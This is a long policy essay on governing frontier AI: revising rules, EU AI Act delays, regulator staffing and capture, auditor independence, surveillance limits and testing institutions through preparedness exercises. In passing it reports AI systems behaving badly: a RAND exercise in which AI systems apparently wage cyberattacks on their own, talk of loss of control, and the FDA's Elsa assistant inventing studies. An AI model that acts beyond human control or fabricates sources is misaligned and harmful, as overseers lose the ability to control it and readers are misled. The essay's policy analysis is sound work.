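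Revising a rule does less damage when the revision is predictable. An AI company can plan more easily for a threshold that changes every January, after a published assessment, than for one that stays the same for six years and then changes after a scandal. The Montreal Protocol was revised often in the 1990s, but each revision gave chemical companies several years' notice. AI changes too quickly for such long notice, so AI companies will probably have to accept more uncertainty than chemical companies did.

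Fast revision can also weaken democratic control, because it usually means that officials decide what elected representatives used to. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges thought that treating such later decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional questions. Courts may therefore resist when an international meeting appears to make domestic law, although this case did not involve a formal adjustment. American courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover a new technology may well lose in court.

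A legislature can let officials revise a rule without giving up control of it. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold, but the Parliament or the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. A legislature could also set a range in advance. California, for instance, could let an agency move the threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and require a legislative vote for anything outside that range. Officials could then respond within weeks to a disclosure like Kaplan's, while elected members would still make the politically important choice of whom the law may cover.

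The objection about lobbying is harder to answer. Every revision gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can afford to lobby every time, while public attention comes and goes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

But stability would also have preserved that weaker law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and two years later his administration sent the legislature dozens of recommendations for strengthening the state's AI rules. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) notes that some of them, including minimum safety standards and a way to shut down models, resemble parts of the vetoed bill. Newsom also planned to order the administrative work to start before the legislature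 had passed anything. This could save months if the bills pass, though it could waste some officials' time if they don't. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on SB 53, so unless each state has a procedure for revising its law, three legislatures may have to correct the same mistakes separately.

### How Europe used flexibility to postpone its rules

Revision can loosen rules, as it has in the European Union. The AI Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, deciding who gets credit, or controlling a medical device. Companies would have to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively,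 delays of 16 and 12 months.

The Commission had a reasonable argument for waiting. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and companies cannot easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. Starting on time might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. But people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will go without the Act's protections for longer, even though they had no part in delaying the standards.

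The Union changed the dates much faster than it had written the law. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The member states' governments gave final approval to the postponement on 29 June 2026, about seven months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The comparison is not entirely fair, because changing dates is simpler than writing a law. Still, it suggests that a delay may be the easiest revision to agree on, since it costs the companies nothing and lets politicians say that they have kept the rule.

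The timing was also bad for companies that had prepared. Final approval came less than five weeks before the first duties were due, so careful companies had already paid to comply, and competitors that had not prepared lost nothing by waiting. If companies learn that deadlines tend to move, fewer will prepare for the next one.

The extra time could be useful if lawmakers spend it adapting the Act to AI agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues think it fits badly. Lawmakers could also have asked for something in return for the delay, such as keeping records of an AI system's decisions, which doesn't require a finished technical standard. If that duty had started in August 2026 and only the rest had been postponed, regulators would have had 16 months of evidence about high-risk systems when the full rules began.

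## Staffing, funding and keeping the institution independent

Records of how AI systems behave are useful only to an institution whose staff can interpret them. They need salaries, legal powers and some protection from both the companies they examine and the politicians who employ them. A government can give the work to existing agencies, create a new one, license private inspectors, or leave part of it to groups funded by donations.

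### Choosing a form

Existing agencies can usually start work sooner than new ones because they already have staff and powers. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues that dozens of them already have the relevant expertise, and that an agency with authority over every use of AI would in effect regulate the whole economy. This argument applies Hayek's point about local knowledge to government, and it works well for AI in hospitals or banks. It works less well for a general-purpose model that can help design a virus, break into a bank and write a school essay, because no existing agency is responsible for the model itself.

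Existing legal powers can also be poorly suited to new problems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat this as an example of "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government stretches laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. They borrow the idea from programming, where each quick fix makes the next change to a program harder.

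Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency. AI companies depend on personal data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, none of which Congress has properly regulated. They argue that rules for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary but would not address those problems. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data, and it would remain in place to deal with whatever technology comes after AI.

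A remit that wide has an advantage they do not stress. R Street warns that agencies overseeing a single industry are the most likely to end up working for it, and an agency that deals with search engines, data brokers and AI developers would have several industries pressing it for different things. But it would also have more enemies in Congress and more to do before it opened. Even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a narrower job, took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010. Someone would also have to decide which companies the agency covers. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* asks whether the AI market includes every company that builds an AI system for its own use, such as the supermarket chain Walmart.

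Licensed private inspectors could grow faster than a government department. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues for verifiers who draw on the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing conditions.

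A company that chooses its own inspector has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by banks to rate the mortgage securities the banks sold. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Britain's boiler insurers had a reason to be strict, because they paid for the explosions they failed to prevent. An AI verifier that had to cover part of any damage would have the same reason, although no verifier could afford to cover a catastrophe.

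Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a variant in which the industry regulates itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. There are no comparable laws or agency for AI.

Philanthropic donors can fund work within weeks, pay salaries that no civil service can match, and support research that embarrasses a government. But a charity cannot force a company to share information, and its donors can decide to stop funding it.

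### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The bills differ in some ways, but each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

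| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage | Revised summary published in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Main powers | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Binding standards; can block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
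| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When it starts | July version: main rules due within 180 days | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and the only one that deals directly with AI that builds better AI. Its regulator could require a company to keep a set amount of human oversight over research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would add civil penalties.

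The July version of FRONTIER gives a more detailed example of an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

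That version was much less careful about staffing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created its regulator in a single line of the definitions. The bill gave the new office no appropriation and no special power to hire, yet expected it to write rules on safety frameworks, license verifiers and set up channels for incident reports, all within 180 days. The office could also raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so it could not have corrected the threshold to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less computing than that.

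### How industries capture regulators

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He explained that each company has more at stake in a rule than each member of the public does. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $10 each to 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company would spend $5 million to stop it, while few people would give up an afternoon to support it for a $10 benefit.

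Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries competed with them, while farmers with lorries wanted high ones. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned more lorries and where rail freight travelled too far for lorries to compete. These patterns fit the theory, although they are only correlations.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because winning made them attractive to employers. Whether the prospect of an industry job corrupts regulators or improves their work seems to depend on whether they can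 earn it through leniency or skill. An AI regulator could ban its evaluators from joining a company they had recently examined, though any such ban makes recruitment harder.

Companies can also shape a regulator before it exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it might have made dangerous models legally harder to stop. Amodei publicly proposed stronger measures the following month, so the draft may not show what the company wants most. Legislators need technical advice from the industry, but they can use it much better if they employ someone who can tell them what a draft leaves out.

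### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Most MAX pilots had not known that MCAS existed.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has let manufacturers' employees do some certification work for decades, and flying became very safe under that arrangement. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and fewer than 50 people at the FAA oversaw them. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

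During testing, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for safety learned of this only after the first crash. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

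Capture is only part of the explanation, since the FAA cannot be blamed in the same way for what Boeing hid from it. The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

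Nielsen sees the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as evidence that markets punish unsafe aircraft, because they cost Boeing billions. The losses were a strong lesson for Boeing and its competitors, but they came after the people aboard two aircraft had died. Everyone at Boeing already knew that a crash would be expensive, and that knowledge didn't prevent either crash.

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all certification itself instead of delegating some of it to manufacturers. Congress kept delegation in a 2020 law but gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees do the work, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

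### Evaluators who need a company's permission

The evaluators now working inside AI companies are more independent than Boeing's certifiers were, because other organisations employ them. But they are there with the companies' consent and see what the companies agreed to show them. An evaluator with a narrow scope could examine a model thoroughly and never hear about a late change to it, just as some FAA engineers never heard about a late change to MCAS. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told senators that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow", and they want compulsory audits.

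Compulsory audits can be unreliable if the company picks the auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

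Much of American policy currently resembles the ordinary Gujarat system. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The White House's SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A regulator could instead assign these private auditors itself and pay them from a levy on the companies. It could also have a different auditor repeat one test in ten. A test of an AI model is harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two competent evaluators may get different results from the same model. Even so, an auditing firm that always found less danger than its rivals would soon stand out.

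A legal right of access would do more than any of these measures to make evaluators willing to criticise companies. An evaluator like METR could then criticise redactions without risking its access. Government evaluators under SAFE would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department rather than on the company's.

### Money and people

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American testing centre is far smaller. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. A June document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts it at $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the centre's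 funding as precarious and about a tenth of its British counterpart's, but its evaluations as consistently rigorous.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many staff a regulator would need. Studying one question there took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. A regulator that studied four such questions at each of five companies every quarter would do 80 studies a year. That would take 2,200 person-weeks, or about 49 people working 45 weeks a year. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including computing, the total would be nearly $20 million. The American centre could not afford this even if it did nothing else, but it is less than 1% of what the FDA spends on regulating drugs.

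Hiring 49 such people is harder than funding their salaries, because the main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 and a good AI researcher can earn several times that at a leading company. The draft that preceded FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre and let it pay experts above the federal scale. Even after authorising money, Congress must vote separately each year to provide it. In June a House committee advanced a narrower bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

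The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a public reason, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A testing body that reports to politicians can warn them quickly, but if it publishes nothing, nobody else can tell whether they ignored the warning.

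Kornbluh wants an AI agency to have its own source of money, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year. This protects an agency from Congress, but its own head can still refuse the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter. Kornbluh also notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

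For this reason, Kornbluh's other proposal may be more durable. It would set firm deadlines for the agency, along with rules that take effect automatically if it misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. Industry so wanted the standards finished, and the agency largely kept to the schedule, in contrast to its record on air quality. If a hostile director left the agency idle under such a system, the strict rule would take effect.

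### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

Private money already exceeds public money in parts of this field. The OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants total more than $130 million, roughly nine to thirteen times the American testing centre's annual budget. Zaremba lists the programme's first subjects as biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation has little experience of giving at this scale. Its nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

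The Foundation has a clear conflict of interest because it controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, and Zaremba, who runs the programme, co-founded the company. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that would serve the business. He called its control over OpenAI illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Researchers who hope for a second grant may also avoid studying whether OpenAI should slow down, even if nobody at the Foundation asks them to.

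OpenAI replies that its nonprofit is in charge. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety questions. Zaremba also wants independent institutions to evaluate models, and a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to pay for this.

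These terms give the Foundation power over the company, but they don't make its grantees independent of the Foundation. The way the Health Effects Institute funds its air pollution research suggests a better arrangement. Carmakers and the EPA each pay about half the institute's budget, and neither controls its results. The OpenAI Foundation could similarly give an outside panel several years of money at a time for model evaluation and let the panel choose the researchers. Its grants for face masks, air cleaning and hospital cybersecurity need much less protection, because the recipients have no reason to adjust their findings to please OpenAI.

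### Limiting what the watchers can see

A well-funded institution with a legal right of access could itself become a danger. Nielsen observes that surveillance helps make fire, aviation and nuclear materials safe, but also gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Chatbot conversations would be an unusually tempting target, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

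The FBI's use of intercepted messages shows how this can go wrong. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which often include Americans' replies. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched this material improperly more than 278,000 times over several years. Some searches concerned people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd.

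Nielsen would rather limit those doing the monitoring by technical design than rely on their good behaviour. One example he gives is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. A DNA manufacturer could send an encrypted order to a screening service, which would compare it with a list of dangerous sequences and return an encrypted yes or no without learning what the customer had ordered.

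Nielsen's other example is a nuclear inspection in which the inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In a method that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014, the inspector shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors. The owner has secretly loaded each detector with the count that a genuine warhead would bring up to a fixed total. If a genuine warhead would add 600 counts to one detector and 250 to another, the owner loads them with 400 and 750, and both end at about 1,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces the same reading on every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake produces uneven readings. To stop the owner from loading detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which of two loaded sets to use with the warhead and which to use with a reference warhead known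 to be real.

Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of surveillance on such principles, but simpler technical limits can help. The FBI's search tools used to include Section 702 material by default. In 2021 the bureau made agents choose to include it, and searches for Americans fell from about 3 million to about 119,000 the following year. The new default was not the only reason for the drop, because one large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure and the FBI also changed its training and approvals.

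Even with encryption, someone can also still choose what the system looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check users' photographs against a secret list of known images of child abuse, using cryptography to hide everything else. Critics objected that a government could make Apple add political images to the list, and the company later abandoned the plan. Similarly, changing one file could make a system that searches private conversations for mentions of nerve agents search for strike organisers. Several bodies independent of each other, such as a court, a regulator and a civil liberties group, should therefore have to approve every change to the list, and the software should reject any change that lacks their digital signatures.

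### Regulators that use AI

An institution that cannot hire enough people might use AI to do some of the work. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, built on Anthropic's Claude, to summarise reports and compare documents. One of the agency's scientists said that AI had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. But several employees told CNN that Elsa invented studies, so they had to check what it wrote. Models have improved a lot since then, and an agency that refused to use them would fall even further behind the companies it oversees.

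Reading faster with AI shortens only part of the work of revising a rule. Suppose officials spend six months collecting evidence and drafting, and the law reserves another twelve for public comment, hearings and approval. If AI makes the officials' part ten times as fast, the revision still takes 12.6 months instead of 18. AI may also lengthen the rest, because it makes objections easier to write. In 2017, without the help of modern AI, people sent the Federal Communications Commission more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million sent by one college student.

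An AI regulator would have to get the best AI assistants from the companies it regulates. A supplier could see what the regulator was asking about, raise its price or withdraw the model during a dispute. If the regulator used Claude to check Anthropic's safety report, which Claude had probably helped to write, it might well overlook the same problems again. Using a rival company's model would reduce this risk, although models from different companies also tend to share mistakes. For confidential work, the regulator could run an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier could withdraw it, but it would be some months behind the best models.

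People who rely on AI can also lose the ability to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Their patients and workload had also changed, so AI may not explain the whole decline. A regulator could check for a similar loss of skill by having its staff review one file in ten without AI and comparing their findings with the AI's.

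## Testing the institution before it is needed

A regulator can check its staff's work to see whether they have lost their skills. It is much harder to tell whether the whole institution would prevent a disaster, because the disaster may not come for decades, and if the institution does prevent it, there is nothing to see.

Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that experts had exaggerated the danger. Engineers had found and fixed real faults, but countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

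Waiting for more quiet years to show whether an institution works takes too long. Suppose a certain disaster would strike in 5% of years if nobody acted to prevent it. A country with a useless institution would still have a 60% chance of ten quiet years in a row, and the chance of having had no disaster would not fall below 5% until the 59th year. Anyone who wants to judge an institution sooner has to score its preparations, rehearse the disaster, or test the institution on small problems.

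### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of scores for epidemic preparedness. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, official counts put COVID-19 deaths at about 2,500 per million people in the United States, 2,200 in Britain and 10 in New Zealand.

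Early studies of many countries were equally discouraging. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, compared the index and a similar World Health Organization (WHO) assessment with deaths in the first half of 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly *more* deaths per person (correlations of 0.31 and 0.37). Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, studied only OECD members, most of them rich, and also found that the index did not predict how well they did.

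Part of the problem was that these studies came so early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and Britain for longer. At first, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*), the largest early study to cover a longer period, estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and income, and the death rate among infected people for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. Neither the index nor the WHO assessment had a meaningful link with either outcome. However, countries where more people said that most people can be trusted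 had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government. If these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

Those are big assumptions. Trust is closely related to income equality and honest government, which may be the real causes, and some of the figures for trust in government are estimates because surveys were missing. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found a similar pattern within one country, with lower mortality where social trust was higher. But *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* describes a study in which infections peaked early in countries with very low or very high trust, perhaps because people who trust each other mix more freely.

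### Why the studies disagree

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) argued that the index appeared to fail because countries were compared unfairly. Countries that prepare well also test more people and record more causes of death, so they report more COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old.

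Ledesma and colleagues dealt with the first problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal. They dealt with the second by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Suppose an old country had 30,000 excess deaths and a young country of the same size had 15,000. If American rates would have produced 30,000 deaths in the old country but only 5,000 in the young one, their ratios are 1 and 3, so the young country did much worse despite having half as many deaths.

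With this measure, the result changed direction. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. Allowing for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same change in steps. A score ten points higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths in the first 300 days, 7% fewer after correcting for missing data, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. Even the last figure was barely distinguishable from zero.

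The benefit depends heavily on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Many poor countries do not record most deaths, so researchers have to model them. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's for countries with low scores. When the researchers used figures from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. Their main result also narrowly missed the strict statistical threshold they had set to allow for testing 57 measures. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that build the index, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

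The *Lancet* study used the same institute's estimates and also adjusted for age, so missing data and age cannot explain the disagreement. Bollyky and colleagues looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died, while Ledesma and colleagues looked at total deaths. If preparedness helped a little with each, the benefit might be too small to detect in either but visible in the total. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more health risks, such as obesity and smoking, which could have removed some of the benefit of a good health system from their estimates.

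The studies have more in common than is clear from their headlines. In the 2023 analysis, the part of the index that best predicted fewer deaths was "risk environment", which includes effective government, inequality, infrastructure and public confidence. It was also the only part that still predicted fewer deaths when the researchers used the other two sets of estimates. Laboratories and written plans may well save lives, but there is stronger evidence that a country needs a government able to use them.

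The United States, for example, still had the highest score in 2021, but its age-adjusted ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Age is unlikely to explain this, since the ratio already allows for it. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, also found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of a selection of countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and confusing public messages. They describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to forecast how a country would behave in a crisis.

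### What Britain learned from its exercises

An exercise comes closer to testing behaviour, because people have to use the plans. Yet the 2023 analysis found no clear link between deaths and whether a country had exercised its response plans.

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, health services, local bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic, already in its seventh week, that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the exercise showed that the health service, social care and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough, that organisations had planned separately, and that people relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of reading the plans. The official conclusion was that Britain's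 preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and the government set up a board in March 2017 to act on them. The board was short of staff within months. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, largely because officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020. In June 2020, months into the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, had known about the exercise and the board, and told the Inquiry he "found that reassuring".

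The preparations for leaving the European Union had some benefits for the pandemic response. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that the preparations gave the government about 15,000 extra staff it could move to pandemic work, and officials had also built up stocks of medicines and learned more about supply chains. But these benefits were luck, because nobody had decided that this was the best way to prepare for a virus.

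Cygnus also tested too little. It started in week seven, so nobody had a chance to stop the virus early, and only 8 of the 42 local emergency groups took part. No British exercise before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The closest was Exercise Alice in February 2016, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and asked for a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned anyone to the exercise's 12 actions, and neither document was finished. The association representing local councils did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022.

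South Korea had learned similar lessons from a real outbreak and built the laboratories and isolation rooms. When COVID-19 arrived, it could test people and isolate cases quickly. The comparison suggests that British officials already knew much of what they needed to know in 2016, and that the failure came afterwards.

The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the design. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that sets out who will do what.

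Britain held the main part of its next pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records, describes the scenario as a new virus from a fictional island. This time participants dealt with the virus's emergence and containment as well as its later spread. The UK government's *pandemic preparedness strategy building our capabilities* (2026) already uses some early findings and replaces an influenza plan from 2011. However, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), the government planned to publish the full report in winter 2026, after a separate exercise on recovery that summer. That is more than a year after the main exercise, and until then outsiders cannot check whether officials are fixing what went wrong.

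### Crimson Contagion

The United States had even less time to learn from its exercises. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating the spread of an influenza virus that tourists brought home from China. Twelve states and many federal agencies, hospitals and companies took part. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

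The *New York Times* published the October 2019 draft report the following March. Officials had disagreed about which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes and medicines for itself. The first American case of COVID-19 came about three months after the draft, and in the spring of 2020 states were again competing for masks and ventilators.

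A government could not have built mask factories in three months, but it could have decided who was in charge. An exercise report should therefore separate the faults that would take money and years to fix from those a minister could correct in a week.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

Few AI exercises have published results. In June 2024, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour exercise on a security incident involving AI, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It held a second exercise in September and used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains what information companies should share about such incidents and how. The playbook is useful, but it doesn't report how long the participants took to reach decisions or what they got wrong, so nobody can use it to judge whether the participants are ready.

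RAND, an American research organisation, has published more about the decisions players made in its exercise Robot Insurgency, in which they acted as senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks of unknown origin. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or AI systems acting on their own, and they had few prepared options for the second case. Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to a loss of control doesn't cover how officials would confirm that one had happened, and this exercise suggests that the omission matters a great deal.

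Both exercises tested only discussion. Nobody had to reach a cloud company at night, persuade it that an order was genuine, and watch a model stop running. A country with working emergency powers over AI could test these steps on a spare copy of a model without interrupting service.

### Scoring a society's readiness for AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a country could withstand misuse of advanced AI in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological attacks, much as the Global Health Security Index measured preparedness for epidemics. It sets out indicators for each of three categories: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity.

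*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that sell AI agents, to assess how their decisions make society more or less able to deal with an agent that goes wrong.

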